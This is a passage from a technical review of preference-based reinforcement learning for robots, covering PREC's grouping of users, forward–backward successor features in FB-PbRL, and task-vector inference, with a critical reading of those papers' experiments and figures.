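The last column uses the paper's main results. The paper's appendix swaps these scores with those for the single most probable reward. This is almost certainly a mistake, because separate evaluations of the same policies agree with the main results in four of the five games.

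The self-supervised column comes closest to testing a label-free encoder in this experiment. In Breakout and Seaquest, the features worked about as well as those trained on rankings. In the other three games, the policies did worse than the best recording, and in Enduro, a racing game that rewards overtaking, the policy scored zero. The labels could still train the head in every case, so the failures suggest that the features lacked information the head needed or encoded it in a form that a weighted sum could not use.

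Adding self-supervision to the ranking loss produced one large gain, in Beam Rider, and one large drop, in Space Invaders. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because each score is an average over 30 games rather than over repeated training runs. The 2019 version of Brown and Niekum, which also used features trained only on rankings, scored 879 in Beam Rider and 967 in Seaquest, compared with 3,817 and 675 here. The two versions differ in details such as how they rescale the weights, but such large gaps between methods this similar suggest that a single run is unreliable.

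The experiment is also a harsh test of self-supervision, whose supposed advantage is that it can use plentiful unlabelled data. The encoder trained only on overlapping snippets of the same 12 recordings that supplied the rankings. Brown and colleagues suggest using exploratory recordings to improve pretraining in future work. They also did not remove the four self-supervised tasks one at a time, so the results don't show which of them helped or whether any did harm.

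### PREC trains one encoder for many users

In the United States, makers of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. If every user had a personal policy, each policy would add to that work. A single policy for everyone would be easier to validate but would ignore people with unusual preferences. In PREC, Kim and colleagues therefore let the manufacturer choose a number of policies, $K$, and divide the users among them.

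Each user labels a small, separate set of segments as good or bad. PREC first pools the segments without their labels. If 30 users each judge 50 segments of 50 steps, one user's data contain 2,500 steps and the pool contains 75,000. Users' labels may conflict, but a given torque moves a given robot in the same way no matter who labels the segment. The pool can therefore train one encoder even when no single reward would suit everyone.

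Kim and colleagues train the encoder for 20 passes through the pool to predict how the state changes in one step. They then discard the prediction network, freeze the encoder and give each group of users its own reward head.

These heads are larger than the weighted sums in the theory above. Each head averages the outputs of three networks, and each network has two hidden layers of 128 units. That makes about 33,000 weights per network and 99,000 per head, nearly as many as in the encoder. With five groups, the heads have almost 500,000 weights to train on the labels, and training the encoder on them too would add only about 100,000. The hidden layers let a head learn a quantity such as energy use, but the error bounds for linear heads do not apply, and PREC's advantage cannot come simply from having few weights to fit.

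### How PREC groups the users

PREC is not given the groups of similar users in advance, so it uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting several models to data without knowing which model each data point belongs to. After the heads have had some initial training, two steps alternate eight times.

The assignment step measures how well each head explains each user's labels. For user $i$ and group $k$, it multiplies the probabilities that the head gives to the labels the user actually chose:

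$$L_{ik}=\prod_m P(y_{im}\mid \text{head } k), \qquad \gamma_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j}\rho_{j}L_{ij}} .$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the fixed share of users expected in group $k$, and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that the user belongs to that group. Each user joins the group with the highest probability.

The training step then updates each head, giving a weight of 1 to labels from users in that head's group and a *leak* weight of 0.05 to labels from all other users.

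Suppose there are two groups. Head 1 has come to favour a level torso and head 2 low energy use. A new user labels three segments:

| Segment | User's label | Chance of "good" from head 1 | Chance of "good" from head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | Good | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | Bad | 0.4 | 0.7 |

For head 1, the product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, since a 0.4 chance of "good" means a 0.6 chance of "bad". For head 2, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072. If both groups are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to group 1 is 0.336/0.408, or about 82%.

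If the user had pressed the wrong button for segment A, that one mistake in three labels would have changed the products to 0.084 and 0.108 and moved the user to group 2. With 50 labels, one mistake would matter only for a user close to the boundary, because the other 49 would usually outweigh it.

The leak is meant to stop a head from overfitting when its group has few members. Its effect depends strongly on the size of the group. With 30 users who give equal numbers of labels, a group of $n$ members supplies this share of the total weight in training its own head:

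$$\frac{n}{n+0.05\,(30-n)} .$$

The share is 91% for a group of ten, 69% for a group of three, and 41% for a user alone in a group. In that last case, the other 29 users together influence the user's reward model more than the user does. The leak could therefore shift the head towards the majority's preferences for the same people a single shared policy would serve poorly.

Kim and colleagues prove that the alternation cannot go backwards under certain conditions. Let $q_{ik}$ be the leak weights rescaled to add up to 1. With two groups and a leak of 0.05, they are 0.952 for the user's own group and 0.048 for the other. Both steps then raise the same objective, or leave it unchanged:

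$$F=\sum_{i}\sum_{k} q_{ik}\,\big(\log\rho_k+\log L_{ik}\big)+\text{constant}.$$

The assignment step puts the largest weight on the group with the largest term in brackets. The training step raises the weighted sum of the log-likelihoods. Since $F$ cannot exceed zero, it must converge, but the method can still end with a poor grouping, as is usual with such methods. The proof also assumes that every round of training raises $F$, which a few epochs of minibatch training do not guarantee.

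The grouping idea has precedents in work on language models. Before PREC, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used expectation-maximisation to learn a mixture of reward models from people with different preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) extends that work with a representation shared between groups. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe learning the groups and their reward models together as novel, to the best of their knowledge. PREC's clearer contributions are the encoder trained without labels, the leak and the application to robot control.

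*PerSPL* (2026) learns a small set of basic reward functions from many users of language models and uses a new user's labels only to decide how to blend them, rather than assigning each user to one group. Its 4,096 input features are also frozen, but they come from an existing reward model that was trained on preferences. The blend gives each user a personal reward, and therefore a personal policy that has to be validated, which PREC is designed to avoid.

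### Thirty scripted users and their mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated bodies from D4RL: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. A program played the part of 30 users. For each segment, it computed three descriptors between 0 and 1, and each user had a different set of weights for them:

- For HalfCheetah and Ant, the descriptors were a stable posture, a consistent direction and closeness to a target speed.
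- For Hopper and Walker2d, they were energy efficiency, a stable posture and a regular gait.

A user labelled a segment good if its weighted score was above 0.5. In the main experiments, each user gave 50 labels for Hopper and Walker2d and 100 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

Two noise settings altered 16% and 28% of the labels. Those figures overstate how many labels were reversed, because the program applied one of five error types at random to each label, and some types only deleted a label or replaced it with a tie. Still, one of the types is harsher than it sounds. The stochastic labeller calls a segment good with probability

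$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-0.5)}},$$

where $s$ is the user's score and $\beta$ is 1 in the milder setting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this probability always lies between 38% and 62%. Even a perfect segment gets the wrong label 38% of the time. Together with deliberate flips, this reverses at least about 10% of all labels in the milder setting and 13% in the stronger one.

### Did PREC find the right groups?

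Because the users are scripted, Kim and colleagues could check the groups against the true weights. They used the *silhouette score*, which compares a user's distance from members of their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1 (higher is better). In this experiment, every user gave 50 labels on every task.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
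| Group users by which segments they liked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Fit a reward network per user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the true descriptors, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The method in the third row receives the three descriptors that determine the labels, but PREC does not. According to Kim and colleagues, PREC does better because it uses the labels of similar users to improve the heads and the groups together, while the other methods first estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels and then group the unreliable estimates.

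That explanation is plausible, but the large lead with five groups may have another cause. Some of the test populations contained only two or three real clusters. A method that always fills five groups has to split a real cluster in those populations, which lowers its score, whereas PREC can leave a group empty. On Ant, PREC scored higher with five groups (0.65) than with three (0.62), possibly because some of the five were empty or nearly empty. Leaving groups empty could be sensible, but it is different from separating five kinds of user. With two groups, where this matters less, PREC's average lead is only 0.02, and on Walker2d it did slightly worse than three of the alternatives.

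### PREC against personal and shared reward models

To test whether the groups lead to policies that users like better, Kim and colleagues trained one policy per group and computed each user's own score for the policy that served them. They report the average over all users, the average over the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is uneven. Their comparison included three earlier methods, each with its own way of handling differences between people.

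*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents VPL, a method that infers a hidden vector for each user from a few of that user's comparisons. The reward model takes the vector as an extra input, so one network can express many preferences. In a simulated maze where users wanted the robot to reach different places, an ordinary reward model averaged their preferences and sent the robot to the wrong goal. With the hidden vector, the robot did nearly as well as one that knew each user's goal. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number of answers needed from a new user. Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on both language models and simulated robots, although Kim and colleagues describe it as designed for language models.

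Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, learn a separate vector for each annotator to predict how that person will label a text. These vectors raised accuracy by 4 to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators. Adding the annotator's ID number to the text instead lowered accuracy. The robot version, IdEmb, joins a learned vector to the raw state and action.

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) trains one reward model for everybody. Its method, abbreviated RLDHP in PREC's experiments, adds a strong penalty that keeps the features close to a fixed bell curve, so that inconsistent labels cannot move the scores far. Despite the "diverse" in the title, the paper's 100 scripted annotators all share one true reward and differ only in how often they err, how short-sighted they are and when they call a tie. The method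 is designed to average out errors, which helps explain why it struggles when users want different things.

With correct labels, PREC with three or five groups did best, or close to it, on all four tasks and all three measures, and this mostly held with noisy labels. Kim and colleagues argue that 50 or 100 labels are too few to fit a vector or a reward model for each person. These results do not isolate the benefit of the frozen encoder, because IdEmb works from the raw state and action and so differs from PREC in both its features and how it handles users. Giving IdEmb the frozen features would have separated the two effects.

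An experiment on Hopper varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC clearly beat both a single pooled model and separate models for each user. With 500 labels per user, the separate models had the highest average and geometric mean. Each of PREC's heads also learns from 500 labels when 30 users in three equal groups give 50 labels each. Much of PREC's advantage may therefore come from pooling enough labels for each head, and once every user can supply that many alone, grouping mainly hides the differences between users.

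### How much did the frozen encoder contribute?

The best evidence on the encoder comes from an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. Kim and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with an ordinary one, set the leak to zero, or did both. The table gives user satisfaction averaged over runs with two, three and five groups.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
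|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.786 | 0.413 | 0.680 | 0.482 |
| Leak only | 0.784 | 0.417 | 0.643 | 0.512 |
| Pretrained encoder only | 0.790 | 0.436 | 0.747 | 0.551 |
| Both components | 0.798 | 0.468 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

With the leak, the pretrained encoder raised satisfaction from 0.643 to 0.766 on Hopper (19%), but only from 0.784 to 0.798 on HalfCheetah (about 2%). The gains were 12% on Ant and 13% on Walker2d. Without the leak, the encoder still helped on every task, by 0.04 on average instead of 0.06. This consistency is the strongest point in its favour, although the experiments cover only three random sets of users.

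The tiny gain on HalfCheetah may reflect the task more than the encoder. All four versions are within 0.014 of one another there, so the reward model may make little difference with these recordings. Shin and colleagues found the same problem in many offline datasets. Training a policy on a constant reward would show whether it applies here.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the version with neither component beats the version with only the leak on all three measures, although Kim and colleagues write that it is the weakest. On Hopper, the gap in average satisfaction is 0.037. The leak therefore seems to help reliably only when the features are already good. For Ant, the reported geometric mean of the version with neither component is 0.421 and its ordinary mean is 0.413. A geometric mean can never exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

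The ablation cannot show why the encoder helps. Kim and colleagues say pretraining keeps label noise out of the features and lets the encoder learn from everyone's recordings, but replacing the encoder removes both benefits at once. They also don't state the noise level for this experiment, and if the labels were correct, protection from noise can't explain any of the gain.

A few more versions would separate the explanations:

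- An encoder that is pretrained in the same way but continues to learn from the labels would show whether freezing matters. Yang and colleagues make this comparison for a representation of long-run behaviour, which the next section covers.
- An encoder pretrained on only one user's segments would show how much pooling contributes.
- A frozen encoder with random weights would show whether it has to learn anything about movement at all, since heads with hidden layers can do a lot with arbitrary features.

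It is also unclear whether PREC benefits from recordings that nobody judged. The method description suggests that the pool consists of the users' own segments with the labels removed. If so, PREC has the same limitation as Bayesian REX, because its encoder trains without using labels but only on trajectories that have them. The experiments would then support predicting movement as a training target, but they would not test whether a much larger store of unlabelled recordings helps further.

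### Easy features and uniform standards

The scripted users' preferences depend on quantities that a dynamics encoder is likely to keep, such as posture, speed and the torques behind energy use. Hopper's state and action together contain only 14 numbers, and the encoder turns them into 128 features, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to force it to discard information. None of the preferences depend on details irrelevant to the dynamics, such as the colour of the floor, so these results could not reveal a failure caused by the encoder discarding such details.

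Gait regularity is the exception, because PREC scores single steps and can detect an irregular gait only through its effects on individual steps. Yet Hopper and Walker2d, the two tasks that include this descriptor, show the largest gains from pretraining. Perhaps the encoder makes those effects easier to detect, or perhaps the gains come from the other two descriptors. Separate results for each descriptor would show which explanation is right.

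The users also all apply the same threshold, calling a segment good when its score is above 0.5. Real people who want the same gait may differ in how strict they are. Suppose a lenient user calls 80% of segments good and a strict user with the same tastes calls 20% good. No single head can predict both sets of labels well, so PREC would probably put the two users in different groups, and the manufacturer would have to validate two policies that do much the same thing. Giving each user a personal threshold might prevent this and would add only one number per person. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

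## Can a representation of long-run behaviour replace the reward model?

A representation of long-run behaviour can replace the separate network that scores behaviour, though a simpler reward function remains inside the representation. In the methods described so far, labels train a reward model, and a policy then trains on that model's scores. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), instead pretrains features that describe where each of many policies leads in the long run. People's comparisons then only have to select one of those policies. With the features frozen, FB-PbRL beat every earlier preference-based method tested on 10 of 16 simulated tasks. When the labels could also change the features, it did so on 15, but that version needs hours of extra training for each task.

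### Counting future visits

The *successor measure* counts how often a policy will visit each state, giving later visits less weight. For a robot that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, the count for state $s'$ is

$$M^\pi(s,a,s')=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s'\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi).$$

The full version also distinguishes the actions taken in $s'$, which the example below leaves out.

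*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a three-state problem small enough to work out by hand. We can picture a robot in a doorway between two rooms. It can stay, go left or go right, and once it enters a room it never leaves. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the policy go left whenever the robot is in the doorway.

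| First action | Visits to doorway | Visits to left room | Visits to right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Going left gives one visit to the doorway and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to the left room. The table doesn't depend on a reward. Once someone supplies a reward for each location, the value of an action is its discounted visits to each location times the reward there, added up. If each step in the left room is worth 1 and each step in the right room 0.5, the three actions are worth 8.1, 9 and 4.5, so the robot should go left.

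The table describes only a policy that goes left. If the right room were worth more, the robot would need the visit counts for a policy that goes right. A representation meant to work for any reward therefore has to cover many policies.

### The forward–backward factorisation

A real robot has far too many states for a table. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate the table with a product of two short feature vectors:

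$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The *forward* features $F$ summarise where the robot will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *backward* features $B$ summarise how the robot can get to $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of recorded steps spent there. The task vector $z$ has as many entries as the feature vectors and identifies one policy in a large family:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z .$$

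To find the policy for a reward $r$, software averages the backward features over the recordings, weighting each state by its reward:

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

Suppose the three states are equally common in the recordings and there are two features. Let $B$ be (3, 0) for the left room, (0, 3) for the right room and (0, 0) for the doorway. The forward features are then (9, 0) for going left and (0, 9) for going right. With rewards of 1 in the left room and 0.5 in the right room, the task vector is (1, 0.5). The products $F^\top z$ are 9 for left and 4.5 for right, as in the table.

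This policy is optimal if the factorisation is exact. Substituting the factorisation into the sum of visits times reward gives $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is then the true value of taking action $a$ and following $\pi_{z_r}$ afterwards. The policy always picks the action with the highest value, so changing its action at any step cannot improve it, which is the standard test of an optimal policy. Finding $z_r$ and choosing actions require no further training.

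The features train on unlabelled transitions, using the fact that the visits from one step are the present visit plus the discounted visits from the next:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^\dagger)=\mathbb 1[s=s^\dagger]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[M^{\pi_z}(s',\pi_z(s'),s^\dagger)\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $s^\dagger$ is any other state drawn from the recordings. A robot already in the left room has 10 discounted visits to that room ahead of it, so going left from the doorway gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Training adjusts $F$ and $B$ until their product satisfies this equation as closely as possible for many randomly chosen values of $z$.

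### What a short feature vector leaves out

With only two features, the example cannot represent a reward for standing in the doorway. The task vector for that reward is (0, 0), so every action scores zero. Touati and Ollivier point out that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, which is another case of the feature-span problem.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorisation needs at least as many features as there are combinations of state and action, which is nine in their example. A robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many, and with fewer features there are always some rewards for which the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large. However, Touati and Ollivier bound the loss when the factorisation is only approximate. If $F^\top B$ is off by $\varepsilon$ on average and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy falls short of optimal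 by at most $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.98$ the total reward cannot exceed 50, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below a third. Since the quantity that $F^\top B$ has to match averages 50, this requires an error below 0.7%.

The training is also circular, because the policy depends on $F$ and $F$ has to predict where that policy leads. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence therefore fails, though training may still converge. On their three-state problem, the predictions still had errors of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Their simplified version, one-step FB, learns the visits of only the fixed policy that produced the recordings, then improves on that policy once. Its errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps.

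One improvement step may fall short of the best policy, but it did better than the original on 8 of 10 groups of harder tasks. The largest gain was on the four-legged robot, where the average return rose from 246 to 645. On the two-legged walker, the average return fell from 400 to 379.

### From comparisons to a task vector

All of this assumes that someone can put a number on states. Yang and colleagues replace the numbers with comparisons. They start by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features, $\hat r(s)=B(s)^\top w$. Inserting it into the formula for the task vector gives

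$$z=\mathbb E\big[B(s)B(s)^\top\big]\,w = H\,w .$$

Pretraining includes a loss that pushes $H$ towards the identity matrix. This encourages the features to be *orthonormal*, meaning that the square of each feature averages 1 and the product of any two different features averages 0. If $H$ is exactly the identity, then $z=w$.

Now take a labelled pair of segments, each $k$ steps long. Let $b^+$ be the average of the backward features over the preferred segment and $b^-$ the average over the rejected one. The segments' total scores are $k\,w^\top b^+$ and $k\,w^\top b^-$. Dividing both by $k$, substituting $z$ for $w$ and putting them into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss

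$$L(z)=-\log\frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+}+e^{z^\top b^-}} .$$

This loss has the same form as the contrastive loss that Chen and colleagues use for images, with the preferred segment as the positive example and the rejected one as the only negative. Training pulls the task vector towards the features of preferred segments and away from those of rejected ones. The loss is also the same as in the earlier logistic regression, with $b^+-b^-$ as the input, so it is convex in $z$ as long as the features are frozen.

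In the doorway example, suppose a person prefers a segment that spends 80% of its steps in the left room to one that spends 80% in the right room. Both spend their remaining steps in the doorway. Their average features are (2.4, 0) and (0, 2.4). Starting from $z=(0,0)$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the left segment is 50%, and one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $z$ to (0.12, −0.12). The policy for that vector already goes left. The length of $z$ doesn't matter, because doubling it does not change which action is best.

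Yang and colleagues say that this removes the need to learn a reward model, but it leaves a linear reward head with 50 or 100 weights, which also select the policy. The earlier error bound still applies, and it still depends on which differences the comparisons test. In the experiments, the backward features depend only on the state, so the reward cannot include the torque applied at each step. Someone who wanted the robot to save energy could only reward states that tend to go with low energy use.

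Two of the conditions are also weaker in practice than in the derivation. The code rescales $z$ to a fixed length and compares vectors by their cosine. Vectors of one fixed length do not form a convex set, so the guarantee strictly covers only the unscaled version, although Yang and colleagues write that the problem stays convex. They check $H$ by confirming that its eigenvalues stay above 0.0001 on the walker tasks. This shows that $H$ has an inverse, but orthonormal features would give eigenvalues near 1.

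Using the cosine may also help by limiting how strongly one absurd answer can count. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with the loss as printed, the predicted probability of a preference always lies between 12% and 88%. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random has a similar effect.

### Letting labels change the features

During pretraining, half of the task vectors are random directions, and the other half are the backward features of recorded states. The vector that best fits a person's comparisons may be unlike any of them, and the policy for it may then be poor. FB-PbRL therefore has a second stage, which repeats the following steps a million times:

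1. The forward and backward features train on unlabelled transitions as before, but only for the current task vector.
2. The preference loss on 256 labelled pairs adjusts both the task vector and the backward features.
3. The policy trains to maximise $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ for the current vector.

Labels now affect the encoder, as they do in REED, so wrong labels can distort it. Getting a policy also now requires further training. For four walker tasks, Yang and colleagues report a total of 18.5 hours of pretraining and 50 hours of fine-tuning, compared with 44 hours for OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues. However, the pretraining could be reused for other tasks with the same robot, and fine-tuning overtook the strongest earlier method after about an hour.

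### Sixteen tasks with 2,000 comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated bodies and on PointMass, a point robot in a four-room maze, with four tasks for each. The unlabelled data came from a program that explored without being given a task. A scripted labeller compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments and counted most close pairs as ties. The table gives average returns over the four tasks and five random seeds, out of a possible 1,000. The last column gives returns for frozen forward–backward features with a task vector computed from 10,000 true rewards instead of labels.

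| Body | Best earlier method | FB-PbRL, frozen | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | Frozen features, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| PointMass | 337 (OPRL) | 69 | 571 | 399 |

These averages are calculated from the individual task results because some of the averages printed in the paper are wrong. The paper lists the frozen version's average on cheetah as 344.7 instead of 423.7, which understates its lead over LiRE, an earlier method that learns from ranked lists of segments. It also lists the average for OPPO, another earlier method, as 200.9 instead of 250.7.

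The frozen version is far ahead on walker, slightly ahead on quadruped and far behind on PointMass. On cheetah and quadruped it even beats the same kind of features with true rewards. That comparison is uneven, because 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments can cover 800,000 recorded steps, while the true rewards cover 10,000. Still, labels that only rank segments can evidently be enough to find a good task vector.

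Fine-tuning beats freezing on every task except one PointMass goal. This comparison was missing for PREC, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the encoder, because fine-tuning also gives the forward features and the policy a million more training steps on the right task. Training those two while keeping the backward features frozen would show how much the labels contribute by reshaping the encoder.

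Another control shows where the advantage over earlier methods comes from. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the labels and used it to guide the training of forward–backward features. This combination scored 537 on cheetah, 601 on walker and 714 on quadruped. It therefore accounts for about 70% of the fine-tuned version's lead over the best earlier method on cheetah and walker, and for nearly 40% on quadruped. So on two of the three bodies, most of the gain seems to come from the long-run features and the way the policy trains on them, and a smaller part from dropping the reward network. (The same comparison lists fine-tuned FB-PbRL at 794.5 on walker, although the main results give 762.9.)

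The policy-training algorithm probably matters too. OPRL, LiRE and CLARIFY, which selects clearer comparisons, all train their policies with implicit Q-learning. On walker, all the earlier methods score between 233 and 254, a suspiciously narrow range for such different ways of learning a reward. Running implicit Q-learning on the true rewards would show whether it can score higher on these recordings.

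On the quadruped, Yang and colleagues also tried an online version, in which the robot collects new experience as it learns. It averaged 665, compared with 284 for an updated version of the 2017 method. They did not compare it with PEBBLE or REED.

### Fewer labels, wrong labels and a neglected corner

To test FB-PbRL with fewer labels, Yang and colleagues used 25-step segments cut from only 10,000 recorded steps. On the quadruped, reducing the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average return by about 10%. On walker, with fewer than 500 comparisons, FB-PbRL fell less than 10% behind the strongest method that receives true rewards. Both results appear to come from the fine-tuned version. The theory applies most directly to the frozen version, so testing that version with 200 labels would reveal more about the theory.

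Short segments don't seem to hurt much. With 2,000 comparisons on walker, the fine-tuned version averaged 776 with 25-step segments and 763 with 200-step segments. A person might find half a second of walking harder to judge than a longer clip, but these labels came from a script.

In the noise test, the quadruped's return fell gradually as the share of corrupted labels rose to 20%, but FB-PbRL still beat all the earlier methods at that rate. Walker's return hardly changed until the rate reached 20%. The test is milder than flipping 20% of the labels, because a corrupted preference could become either the opposite preference or a tie. If those were equally likely, only about 10% of the clear preferences were reversed. The quadruped lost so little return with a tenth of the labels that 2,000 were probably more than enough to compensate for these errors.

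Neither fine-tuning nor plentiful labels fixed the poor results on PointMass's bottom-right goal, where the data are sparsest. The recordings cluster near the start in the top-left room, and fine-tuned FB-PbRL scored 927 on the top-left goal but only 6 on the bottom-right one. The frozen version scored 12 there, and the best earlier method, CLARIFY, scored only 78. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to this imbalance in the data.

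The recordings are probably only part of the explanation. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, computed task vectors for the same four goals from numerical rewards. Across four kinds of features, the bottom-right goal had the lowest average return, 182, but individual scores ranged from 2 to 402, so features trained in another way can evidently perform better with sparse recordings.

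The labels may have added to the problem. On PointMass most segments earn almost no reward, so Yang and colleagues switched off the tie rule, which would otherwise have applied to nearly every pair. The labeller then had to choose by tiny differences in reward that a person could hardly see. This could help explain why the frozen version averages 69 with labels, while the same kind of features averages 399 with true rewards.

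### Finding the task vector from numerical rewards

Two other methods improve the choice of task vector without changing the pretrained features or policies. Both use numerical rewards rather than preferences, so neither is a PbRL method, but they address problems that FB-PbRL also has.

The usual way to compute a task vector from rewards is *least squares*, which minimises the average squared difference between the true reward and $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi$ stands for the features. Tu and colleagues, in work from October 2026, show that this can put states in the wrong order. Suppose there is one feature. It equals 1 in ordinary states, which make up 98% of the data and have a reward of 0.3, and 0.5 in goal states, which make up 2% and have a reward of 1. The least-squares weight is

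$$z=\frac{0.98\times 1\times 0.3+0.02\times 0.5\times 1}{0.98\times 1^2+0.02\times 0.5^2}\approx 0.31 .$$

Ordinary states then score 0.31 and goal states 0.15, so the policy avoids the goal. A weight of −1 would give scores of −1 and −0.5, which are poor estimates of the rewards but correctly rank goal states higher. Training on a label that compares a goal state with an ordinary one would push the weight below zero. This may be why labels did better than true rewards on cheetah and quadruped, but nobody has tested that explanation.

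Tu and colleagues bound the loss from using an estimated reward $\hat r$ by

$$\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\cdot\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the error in the reward and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the successor measures of the policies that are best for $\hat r$ and for the true reward. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. An estimated reward can therefore be badly wrong and still cost nothing, provided that it leads to the same behaviour. Least squares only reduces errors in the reward.

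Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector. It divides the states into a high-reward set $G$ and the remaining states $N$, and minimises

$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)^\top z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)^\top z}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\phi(s)^\top z-\phi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first two terms raise the lowest scores in $G$ and lower the highest scores in $N$. The third term keeps the scores close to the least-squares scores. On nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks with five kinds of features, the average success rate rose from 28.7% to 35.1%. On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average return rose from 563 to 619. The search takes about a second. Tu and colleagues chose a different $\lambda$ for each kind of feature in the navigation and manipulation tests. They say that they observed the link between the order of rewards and the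 resulting behaviour but did not prove it.

Adding features to widen the feature span can lower the success rate. In a further test on one maze, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features but 9% with 500, using the same number of reward samples. BLS still succeeded 80% of the time with 500. Its first two terms only need states to be divided into high and low, which is close to what good/bad labels provide, so a version for preferences looks feasible. The paper shares an author with FB-PbRL.

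*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) drops the stored set of rewards and lets the robot find the task vector by acting. The method, OpTI-BFM, observes a numerical reward after every step. It fits a task vector to these rewards by least squares and keeps a region of other vectors that are still compatible with them. The robot then follows the policy with the highest predicted return under the most favourable vector in that region. It performs well if that vector is right; otherwise, the new rewards rule the vector out and the region shrinks.

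On 12 tasks with the walker, cheetah and quadruped, this matched the standard method within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, while the standard method used 50,000 rewarded samples. Rupf and colleagues also prove that the total shortfall after $n$ episodes grows roughly as $d\sqrt n$ for $d$ features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect features, a reward within their span, and a task vector that changes only between episodes.

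People could not easily give this feedback directly, since 5,000 scores at four seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. But the principle could also apply to comparisons, because the region of plausible vectors depends on a matrix with the same form as the comparison matrix for labels.

### Other sources of features

The step from comparisons to a task vector works for any pretrained family of policies in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, not just those built on forward–backward features. Yang and colleagues derive the same loss for HILP, which places states close together in feature space when the robot can move between them quickly. Its reward for a step is $(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z$, so the robot gets more reward for moving through feature space in the direction of $z$.

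This has a consequence for labels that the derivation does not mention. The average over a segment is

$$\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)=\frac{\phi(s_{k+1})-\phi(s_1)}{k},$$

because all the terms in between cancel. Only the first and last states count. If a smooth walk and a lurching one start and end in the same states, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. HILP features may suit a preference about where the robot should go, but they are a poor choice for one about how it should move.

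Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, extend latent self-prediction from the next step to the long run. A predictor $T$ receives the features of the current state, an action and a task vector, and learns to satisfy

$$T\big(\phi(s),a,z\big)\approx\psi(s')+\gamma\,T\big(\phi(s'),a',z\big),$$

where $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi_z$ would take next. The state encoder $\phi$ supplies the information needed for control, such as joint speeds. A separate task encoder $\psi$ defines which rewards the model can express. For PbRL, $\psi$ would be the part that has to match people's preferences. In tests on 65 tasks with numerical rewards, TD-JEPA matched or beat the other methods overall, especially when it learned from camera images.

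Published scores are not yet a reliable guide to which features are best. These are average returns on four cheetah tasks, all with true rewards and least-squares or similar task vectors:

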